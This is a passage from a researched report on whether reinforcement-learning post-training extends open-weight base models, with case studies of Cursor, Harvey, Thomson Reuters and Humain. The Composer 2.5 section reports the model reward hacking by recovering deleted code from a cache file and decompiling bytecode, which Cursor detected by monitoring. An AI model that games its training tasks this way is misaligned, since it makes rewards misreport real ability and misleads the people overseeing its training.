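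MATH-500 is weak evidence for this conclusion. The base model already scored 96.2, so training could add less than four points, and Qwen's pretraining text probably included some of the test. On Omni-MATH, training could have added 31 points but did not raise the score.

But even if 69.1 were a hard limit on Omni-MATH, the trained model's pass@1 was still about 40 points below it. Yue and colleagues found a gap of more than 40 points with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried. The training method therefore limits a developer in this position long before the base model does.

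A high pass@256 is also of little use to a customer. Someone has to pay for 256 attempts and then pick out the right one, which a checker can do for contest mathematics but not for a legal memo. If training raises the chance of success from 1 to 50 per cent, the average number of attempts needed falls from 100 to 2. For a developer with few chips, a fiftyfold cut in the cost of a correct answer is a large gain, whether or not the model could find that answer before training.

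### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64), so some of the base models' success at large k may be luck.

Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems their models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six, after the team removed problems that looked easy to guess and set aside one unclear case. The trained model had one for four of six.

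Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), a group led from Microsoft Research Asia, reached a different result by checking reasoning on a larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, the model ByteDance had trained from it. They counted a problem as solved only if an attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning. On that measure, DAPO scored higher than Qwen2.5-32B at every k up to 1,024.

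They also explain why a reward that depends only on the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability β. If a share p of attempts is sound, the average advantage that GRPO gives a sound attempt is

(1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α exceeds β, so training favours sound reasoning even though the checker never looks at it. The proof assumes that each group contains both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't cover problems the model never solves.

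The judge in this experiment was a model with 8 billion parameters. If it wrongly rejected sound but untidy working, it would have penalised the base model more than DAPO. Yue and colleagues also saw base models catch up in programming, where luck can't explain the results because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the catching up in mathematics, but not the whole pattern.

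### Longer training

NVIDIA's *ProRL* study (2025) argued that most experiments had stopped too soon and focused too much on mathematics. It reported that, after longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks, a model solved problems that the original had failed in a great many attempts. The study started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was already post-trained. To keep the model trying new approaches over a long run, NVIDIA used DAPO's looser clipping and its filtering of uninformative groups. It also periodically reset the reference copy that limits how far the model may drift.

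*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) later went through ProRL's successes and failures question by question. Four of the eight people who wrote it had also worked on ProRL. Both models got the same number of attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 depending on the test.

| Solved at least once by | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only ProRL (version 2) | 9 | 39 |
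| Only the starting model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, most of them outside mathematics, but it failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance would explain some gains and losses, since a model that succeeds once in several thousand attempts may or may not succeed in a given sample, but it wouldn't produce such a lopsided split.

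On puzzles, the answer depends heavily on the task. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 per cent, but the base and trained models both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On a harder set, ProRL's first version stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, it scored 28 per cent on the first attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the base model, but after 1,024 attempts it had reached only 30 per cent and the base model 40.

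The losses don't seem to be an unavoidable result of further training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a true base model, on the same problems by two methods. The base solved 63 per cent of Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, when given 256 attempts at each question. After supervised fine-tuning it solved 67 per cent, and after reinforcement learning 55 per cent, although reinforcement learning gave the better score on a single attempt. A developer who needs a model to keep finding varied solutions, perhaps because more training will follow, has a reason to combine the two methods.

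### Problems just out of reach

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what Qwen was pretrained on, so none of these experiments can show whether a solution is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, each requiring two to ten arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

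On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, just as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, the result depended on how hard the training problems were. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points and also helped on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard brought little or no gain in pass@128.

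This explains much of the conflict between the earlier results. Modern base models already know contest mathematics well, so reinforcement learning adds little at large k. Most of ProRL's new successes came on tasks outside mathematics, some of which pretraining may have covered less thoroughly. Developers can also apply this finding by choosing practice problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves when given many, and by updating the selection as the model improves.

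An artificial language from University College London makes it easier to see how a model can go beyond what its base can do. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only if that letter was right. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than 256 tokens.

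During reinforcement learning the model began to merge steps in ways that never appeared in its pretraining, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". On the two hardest groups of problems, the base solved none in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved some within 16. The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, after fine-tuning it to simplify logic circuits one step at a time. Reinforcement learning again produced valid shortcuts, including one that neither the examples nor the training problems required.

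With a higher token limit, the base model might have solved these problems the slow way, so the new ability is a shorter method built from familiar steps. That is still valuable, since much human expertise consists of such shortcuts. But the base model had to learn the steps first. When Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained models on text that rarely applied several reducing steps in a row, reinforcement learning failed to produce reliable shortcuts.

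Tool-use tasks also require a model to combine many steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, with 64 attempts at each, the original model solved 77 and the trained version solved 81, gaining five and losing one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22 per cent of the time, so this is only a hint that training added ability.

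Cursor's finding that Composer 2's average and best-of-K scores rose together points the same way on a far larger scale. The curves in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, which cover a held-out set of tasks and CursorBench, differ from the flat or falling ones from contest mathematics, and long programming tasks leave plenty of room for new combinations of steps. These results make a strict ceiling less plausible but don't rule it out, because a modest K can't show whether a solution is new or was only rare before training. The curves also begin after Cursor's continued pretraining and fine-tuning, so they don't compare Composer 2 with the Kimi K2.5 that Cursor downloaded.

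### What a better base is worth

For a developer choosing among open bases, it may matter more how the base affects the return on reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this with chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of possible continuations, and ran reinforcement learning on puzzles. In all, they tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The results fit a simple formula:

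score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ a fixed reference amount. A lower loss predicted a higher score after training, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. The slope g, the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, grew with the number of pretraining tokens.

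With a better base, a model therefore scores higher at a given amount of reinforcement learning compute and improves faster as compute grows. Suppose two developers each gain five points from every tenfold increase in compute, but one is five points ahead at equal compute because it has a better base. The other needs ten times as much compute to catch up. If the better base also makes the model improve faster, the other developer needs even more. For a developer with few chips, switching to a stronger free base could raise scores more than any increase in training its chips allow.

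Pass@16, by contrast, stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning in all but the smallest models, and additional pretraining often raised it more. Shen and colleagues examined individual positions and found that training on easy puzzles mostly reinforced correct moves the model already favoured. Training on hard puzzles sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5 per cent, but it also made wrong moves more likely. These two effects partly cancel out in the average, so pass@16 can stay flat even when the model has learned to find correct moves it rarely chose before.

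Chess models this small are very different from Kimi K2.5, but the team found the same relationships in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model with 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Still, the formula describes only the range before scores level off, and nobody has shown that it holds for models a thousand times larger.

Cursor's experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B is the nearest thing to a test on a commercial model. Cursor gave copies of the model three amounts of continued pretraining, each the same multiple of the one before. The copies with a lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards, in line with the chess result. But Cursor compared the rewards after a fixed number of steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether lower loss raises the final reward or only speeds up early learning. The copies with lower loss had also seen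 more code, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Cursor still acted on the idea when it chose Kimi K2.5, as one of its tests was how well each candidate predicted Cursor's own codebase.

It may also matter whether the downloaded model is a true base. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school arithmetic. When the model had already been fine-tuned with supervision on the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Much of the expansion may therefore have happened before a developer receives a post-trained model. This can't explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, because they used true bases. On harder problems in *RL Excursions*, direct reinforcement learning also never caught up with the versions that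 had seen worked solutions.

### When the base lacks the knowledge

Reinforcement learning is least useful when the model never succeeds, because extra compute then mostly produces more failed attempts. One remedy is to show the model a few solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled each problem 256 times to find those at or just beyond the model's reach. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 of them, and reinforcement learning followed. After three such rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain depended on the teacher's few solutions, so this is partly distillation.

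A few solutions can teach a model a method it lacks, but not a whole field of knowledge. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) attributes language models' difficulty in learning chess to their weak internal understanding of the game, which reinforcement learning alone may not overcome. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) supplied chess knowledge first, through supervised training on specially built datasets. Their 7-billion-parameter model surpassed the leading open reasoning models at chess.

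For a large field such as tax law or a company's private code, the equivalent is continued pretraining on domain text. The word-problem experiments suggest that a small amount of exposure can be enough. Zhang, Neubig and Yue put some problems in an unfamiliar setting, changing the objects and names but keeping the same arithmetic. When simple examples of that setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of pretraining, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it. At 1 per cent it did, even on problems of 20 operations. They also found that splitting a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems.

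Nothing in that experiment shows that 1 per cent is the right figure for a large model, but it gives a scale for the cost. One per cent of Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens is 155 billion, somewhat less than the 200 billion that Thomson Reuters used. With 32 billion active parameters, the compute is

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (155 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP

or about 0.5 per cent of what went into K2.5. At 35 per cent of an H800's peak speed that takes some 24,000 GPU-hours, which cost about $48,000 at $2 an hour. On 256 chips it would take four days.

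A developer who can't rent a block of closely linked chips needs a smaller base model. Text may be harder to get than chips, since few organisations own 155 billion tokens on any one subject, and repeating a small collection many times teaches the model less than fresh text. The developer also has to keep the model from forgetting what it already knew, then repeat at least some post-training, as Cursor did, so that the model can use what it has learned.

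## How close the models built on open bases in 2026 come to the frontier

A developer who downloads an open base starts some months behind the best closed models and has to make up the difference with its own training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open release, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score and counted the days between them. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. It still led the open models on 3 December, but was then 93 days behind because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

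The gap also grows while a developer trains. A base that is 95 days behind at release is about five months behind after two months of further training. The developer then needs five months' worth of progress in its own field to match the best public models. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may also have had unreleased models with the same scores even earlier.

Other general measures give slightly longer delays. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a delay of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

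Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap has broadly held since then. On three of the institute's new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June.

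The measured gap depends on the choice of test as much as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on eight tests with private questions. Leaked questions and tuning towards public tests may each explain part of the difference. A company with an unusual task may therefore find that its base model is further behind than the public scores suggest.

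### Composer 2 and 2.5

Cursor's first results illustrate that problem. The table gives scores from *Composer 2 Technical Report* for Cursor's model, its base and two leading closed models of early 2026. SWE-bench Multilingual tests models on fixing real faults in software projects, and Terminal-Bench tests them on command-line tasks. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, files and instructions.

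| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, in Cursor's harness | 65.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, each developer's own figure | 73.0 | 73.7 | 77.8 | – |
| Terminal-Bench, Cursor's comparison | 47.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| Terminal-Bench, each developer's own figure | 50.8 | 61.7 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

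On CursorBench, Cursor's private test, the K2.5 base scored nearly 28 points below GPT-5.4, and Cursor's training closed about nine-tenths of that gap. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain from that training depends on the base score used. It is 8.6 points over the 65.1 that Cursor measured in its own harness, but 0.7 points over the 73.0 that Moonshot reported.

Composer 2 had an advantage in Cursor's harness because it was trained there throughout reinforcement learning. K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower in that harness than Moonshot had reported, and Z.ai's open model GLM-5 scored 6.4 points lower than Z.ai had reported. Opus 4.6 scored only two points below its reported result. Part of Composer 2's gain over K2.5 therefore comes from training with Cursor's tools. This helps Cursor customers, who would otherwise use K2.5 with the same tools, but programmers who can choose any harness gain much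 less.

The harness also affects the measured distance to the frontier. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 was about five points behind GPT-5.4 in Cursor's comparison, but more than 13 points behind the score OpenAI reported. Some of the difference comes from refusals, since OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the tasks and Cursor counted them as failures. Cursor's comparison also mixes harnesses, because Cursor took Opus's score of 58.0 from the official leaderboard, where the model ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

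Composer 2, released in March 2026, almost exactly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, so Composer 2 was about four months behind on that test. On CursorBench, it beat Opus 4.6 and trailed only GPT-5.4 among the models compared.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* argues that the private test is a better guide than public ones. On SWE-bench Verified, an older public test, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3, close to GPT-5's 74.9, although GPT-5 did better on broader tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that models could reproduce solutions from memory. These are good reasons to distrust small differences on public tests, but Composer 2 still has an advantage on the private test because its own maker wrote it.

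Cursor's benchmark results cover only programming, so "frontier-level" applies only to that field. A model trained mainly on code may have become worse at medicine or French, and these scores wouldn't show it, though that hardly matters to someone who wants a programming assistant.

Composer 2.5 has the same base as Composer 2, so its improvement comes from Cursor's training. Cursor calls it "a substantial improvement in intelligence and behavior" and says it works better on long tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model began to solve most of its practice problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In some of them, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild the feature so that the program passed its original tests.

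Cursor also found a way to correct individual mistakes in a long rollout. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, then recovers and finishes the job, the final reward hardly reflects the error. Cursor inserts a short hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. Because the training targets come from the model itself, this method doesn't need a stronger model to copy.

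As its training tasks got harder, Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered the deleted code instead of rewriting it. In one case it read a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools. A rising reward can reflect better cheating, which is a particular risk for a company that judges progress on tasks it made itself.

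### Tenet and the effect of the harness

Tenet, which Harvey announced in August 2026, began much closer to the frontier because its base was the newer Kimi K3. Harvey and its partner Fireworks published scores from before and after training. The main test is Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which gives a model a folder of client documents and asks for finished work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the work meets every grading criterion.

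| Test | Written by | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB, all-pass | Harvey | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, all-pass | Harvey | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | Mercor | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | Crosby | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench, hard questions | Scale AI | 36.0% | 36.8% |

The all-pass rate exaggerates small improvements. If each of the 50 or so criteria in a LAB task were an independent test with the same chance of success, raising that chance from 95.6 to 96.8 per cent would raise the all-pass rate from 10.8 to 19.7 per cent. Real criteria aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a case will fail many of them together, so the actual change in the success rate per criterion was probably different. The all-pass rate nearly doubled without the model becoming twice as good at law, but the increase matters commercially because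 a lawyer has to repair any memo that misses a point. K3 costs $5.62 per task and Tenet costs $5.92, so the cost of each fully successful task fell from about $52 with K3 to $30 with Tenet.

The two LAB scores also come from different testers. Harvey ran Tenet itself but took K3's score from Vals, an independent testing company, because Vals's results closely track Harvey's own methods. Artificial Analysis got a very different result for K3 using a simple harness and a different model as the judge. Kimi (2026), a page on Moonshot's product website, reports that K3 without Harvey's training passed 26.7 per cent of tasks in that test, compared with 14.2 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. The change of harness and judge therefore moved K3's score by 16 points, nearly twice the apparent gain from Harvey's training.

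If K3 was already ahead of Fable 5 on legal work, as that result suggests, Moonshot deserves some of the credit for Tenet's high ranking. In the same Artificial Analysis test, the earlier Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks. A developer who had spent months training K2.6 for law might have gained more by waiting for K3.

Harvey's results on APEX Agents make it possible to separate the harness from the training. Mercor, which wrote the test, had measured K3 at 58.8 per cent in its own harness. Harvey ran the same untrained model in Harvey's harness, which gives it direct access to the files, and K3 scored 67.5. After training, it scored 74.0. So:

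- gain from the harness: 67.5 − 58.8 = 8.7 points
- gain from the training: 74.0 − 67.5 = 6.5 points

More than half the improvement required no training. Harvey's harness also raised Fable 5's score by 7.7 per cent but lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.2 per cent. Harvey's main ranking uses Mercor's published scores for the other models, so it compares Tenet in a harness that raised its score with models tested in a standard one.

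Tenet gained 6.2 points on Redline Bench, which is a cleaner result because Harvey used Crosby's own harness there. Neither benchmark was part of the training. However, Mercor is not fully independent, since it also helped Harvey produce training data. The gain on PRBench was not statistically significant. On LAB Contracts, Tenet ranked first, two points ahead of K3, a difference of one task out of 50.

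Harvey's experiments with other open models suggest that training matters more on narrower tasks. In a takeover, a lawyer may have to search up to 80 million tokens of company documents for risks. On this task, no model or ready-made agent that Harvey tried met more than 43.8 per cent of the criteria. Harvey then gave GLM-5.2 a harness in which a lead agent searches the documents with code and delegates some of the reading to other agents. Before Harvey trained it, the model scored 46.1 per cent with this harness. Training on the model's most thorough attempts raised the score to 60.1 per cent, mainly because the model learned to delegate more of the reading.

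Harvey trained GLM-5.2 for another product, which extracts facts from thousands of documents into a table. The trained model beat the strongest rival by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 points on citations, at about a tenth of the cost per cell. Harvey wrote the tests for these tasks, but a follower could plausibly get ahead of the frontier on work this specialised, which closed laboratories tend to neglect.

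Harvey and Fireworks found no significant loss on four tests of legal knowledge, but these tests can't rule out losses outside law. Such losses would be easier to reverse than Cursor's because Harvey used LoRA and can switch off the added weights for work that doesn't need them.

### Thomson's seven months

Thomson Reuters measured forgetting more widely than Cursor or Harvey did. Chen and colleagues tested the larger Thomson model, its Qwen base and several rivals in the same harness. The overall average covers 24 categories, ten of them legal.

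| Test category | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | 78.2 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

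Thomson closed most of the gap to Opus 4.8 on this average, but one category accounts for a large part of the gain. Political neutrality rose by 45.8 points. Spread over 24 categories, that adds 1.9 points to the average, more than a third of the total gain of 5.5. An institution may care a great deal about neutrality, but it is a matter of values and not of ability. Without it, the averages are:

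- Qwen3.5-397B: 74.0
- Kimi K3: 77.6
- Thomson-1.0-Large: 77.7
- Claude Opus 4.8: 79.3

By this measure, Thomson was about level with a newer, larger open base that needed no further training. Thomson takes much less compute to run, though, because it has about a sixth as many active parameters.

Chen and colleagues say their training bridged up to seven months of progress by the leading companies. They count from November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and describe Qwen3.5 as broadly comparable to the frontier of that month. The period ends in June 2026, when Anthropic released Sonnet 5 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Thomson scores higher than both on the overall average.

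Both dates are uncertain. The main comparison includes none of the three models from November, so it doesn't show whether Qwen3.5 matched them. GLM-5.2 is an open model, and Sonnet 5 is not Anthropic's strongest. Sonnet 5 also scored slightly below its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on this mix of tests, so a higher average doesn't reliably indicate a later model. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored below Thomson too, but in the overall comparison Chen and colleagues ran Thomson with reasoning and GPT-5.5 without it. The latest closed flagship that Thomson beat with both models reasoning was GPT-5.4, which was available by March. That would make the progress about four months, if Qwen3.5 was level with the best November models.

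Seven public legal tests give a better idea of what the training added to Thomson's main subject. The average rose from 63.2 to 69.6, compared with 72.5 for Opus 4.8. That closes about two-thirds of the gap, and the gain of 6.4 points is close to Tenet's on outside tests once the harness is the same. The improvement was uneven:

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
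| Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| ContractScrub | 40.9 | 56.3 | 61.7 |
| Bar exam, multiple choice | 86.8 | 90.8 | 94.7 |
| LEXam, law school questions | 83.5 | 82.9 | 93.9 |

The LAB scores are far higher than Harvey's, evidently because Chen and colleagues give credit for partly successful work. Thomson nearly matched Opus on that test of practical work but was 11 points behind on law school questions, where it did no better than its base. This fits the view that later training improves how a model works more easily than what it knows. Thomson's continued pretraining was supposed to add knowledge, but the law school results show little sign of this.

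Another experiment makes the gain look more like elicitation. Chen and colleagues had the Qwen model, without the further training, write three answers to each question and then combine them into a fourth. This raised its average on four groups of tests from 65.1 to 71.2, while Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer. The extra computation per question therefore recovered about nine-tenths of what training had added on those tests. The same method raised Thomson's score by only two points. Training is still cheaper for a busy service, because the company pays for it once, while combining answers costs about four times as much on every question.

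### What Thomson forgot

The larger Thomson model's coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The smaller one's fell by 2.4 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Most of the larger model's loss came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, where its score dropped from 54.0 to 48.3, or about five of the 89 tasks. Its score for fixing faults in real software projects barely changed.

Chen and colleagues call coding the only domain with mild forgetting, but the robustness score fell by more, from 66.7 to 60.3. One of its two parts tests whether the model notices that a legal question lacks essential facts, and Thomson improved on it, from 52.7 to 57.9. The other tests whether the model refuses to build an argument on an overruled precedent when a user tells it to. If the robustness score is a simple average of the two, the score on the second test must have dropped from about 81 to 63. That would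 be a serious loss for a model that lawyers will use, and it doesn't show in the overall average for safety and values because political neutrality rose so much. The smaller model improved on robustness, so the loss isn't inevitable.

The team retrained the model's values before teaching it any law. Snowdon, the intermediate version from that stage, had already fallen to 47.7 on Terminal-Bench, to 42.2 on robustness and from 70.6 to 56.3 on LAB. Later training recovered much of the loss in robustness and raised LAB above its original score, but barely changed Terminal-Bench. The forgetting therefore came mainly from retraining the model's values, and much less from the legal training. A developer who is content with the base model's values might avoid most of it.

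The model kept most of its general abilities. Scores on graduate-level science and a broad knowledge test changed by less than two points, and the score on a set of simulated office tasks rose from 89.4 to 93.5. Thomson Reuters, to its credit, published losses that a narrower set of tests would have missed. However, its own staff and experts wrote 20 of the tests, which together contain more than 11,000 questions, and while writing questions in-house protects against leaks, those questions also reflect what the company sells.

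The company also asked 35 attorney editors to compare Thomson with five closed systems without knowing which system wrote which answer. Across about 2,000 legal questions, they preferred Thomson's answer in 54 to 64 per cent of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival's in 26 to 33 per cent. They rated the answers about equally sound in law but found Thomson's more complete. Thomson could search the company's legal and news databases, while the others had only web search, so the result is better evidence about the whole product than about the model.

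It is unclear how much the databases contributed. On legal questions, the editors preferred the full system to a version with news search but no legal tools by 57 per cent to 24. Against the model alone, the full system won 41 per cent and lost 40. News search by itself may have distracted the model, but the two results don't support a simple claim that private data explains Thomson's lead.

### Humain and developers under chip controls

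In September 2026 Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented humain-m3, an Arabic model based on MiniMax-M3, a Chinese open model from June. *大模型出海有新模式！沙特基于MiniMax底座，打造本土阿拉伯语大模型* (王, 2026), an article from a Shanghai district's official account, reports that the model was trained further on more than 1 trillion tokens of Arabic. In Humain's own evaluation, it averaged 89.37 per cent on seven public Arabic tests and came first on five. The article gives no scores for the original MiniMax-M3, so these results don't show how much the Arabic training added. They also cover only Arabic, in which the leading closed laboratories may have invested less.

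Humain also probably did not do the training. 王 credits its team with adapting the model, but the company's press release, HUMAIN (2026), says that Humain commissioned the model and MiniMax developed it. The press release is more believable because Humain would gain from claiming the work. Humain paid MiniMax, the base's maker, to continue training, which avoids the need for a large technical team but leaves the buyer with less experience for the next model.

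The project does show what a Chinese developer could manage while United States chip controls were in force. With 23 billion active parameters, 1 trillion tokens take

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

which is about 2 per cent of the compute in Kimi K2.5's pretraining. MiniMax was working on its own base, however, so this isn't evidence about a barred company that relies on somebody else's. Nor is Saudi Arabia cut off from American suppliers. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the kingdom as pursuing major American technology partnerships alongside its Chinese ones.

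Cursor, Harvey and Thomson Reuters all trained on Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, which Chinese companies can't legally buy. Their results show what a company can achieve with an open base and the newest hardware. A Chinese company could download the same weights, but would have to run its rollouts on slower chips or find a legal way to rent faster ones.

Several Chinese companies have built on another firm's base under these controls. ByteDance used one for DAPO, and DeepSeek used others for its distilled models, but both companies also pretrain their own models, so they used these bases for research, not out of necessity. Sina Weibo, which built VibeThinker-3B on a small Alibaba base, is a closer match to a compute-constrained developer.

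VibeThinker's win over Gemini 3 Pro on the 2026 AIME is good evidence that a company under chip controls can reach the frontier in contest mathematics by building on another firm's base model, but weak evidence about programming or legal agents. Training those agents can involve rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens on a model hundreds of times larger than VibeThinker.

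## Whether post-training and serving are outgrowing small chip stocks

A developer who downloads an open base model still needs chips for reinforcement learning and for serving customers. Both needs have grown quickly since 2024. If they keep growing, a small developer could fall behind even if it starts from an excellent free model.

### How little a rollout teaches

In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it may write thousands of tokens before a checker marks the result right or wrong. In Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares the two in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Late in pretraining, each token offers about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail reward offers at most 1 bit for the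 whole rollout:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. The result is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.29 when it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, pretraining therefore offers about 30,000 times as much information per token. With rollouts of a million tokens, which Ord thinks plausible for long agent tasks, it offers about 3 million times as much.

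Ord warns that these are upper limits, and that some bits are more useful than others. For example, the 5.3 million rollouts used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced at most 5.3 million bits of right-or-wrong reward, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits a token, pretraining its base model offered about 5.5 terabytes. Yet training on that reward raised the model's AIME score by 62 points, which makes sense if the base model could already do much of the mathematics and only had to learn which of its existing behaviors to keep.

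Finer grading gives the model more to learn from. Harvey's tasks have about 50 criteria each, so one rollout could in principle yield up to 50 bits, but another model has to read and grade the work. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes the same trade-off more generally: rewards based only on the outcome take little compute but give a weak signal, while learned verifiers that score intermediate steps take more compute.

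Reinforcement learning also uses chips poorly, as R1-Zero's low utilisation showed. Generating rollouts one token at a time is slow. If the trainer needs a complete batch, chips that finish short rollouts sit idle until the longest one ends, and agents also pause while their code runs. In newer systems, some chips generate rollouts continuously while the others train the model and send out new weights after each step, even if rollouts are half finished. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that this arrangement reached about the same final score as the usual one with much less compute.

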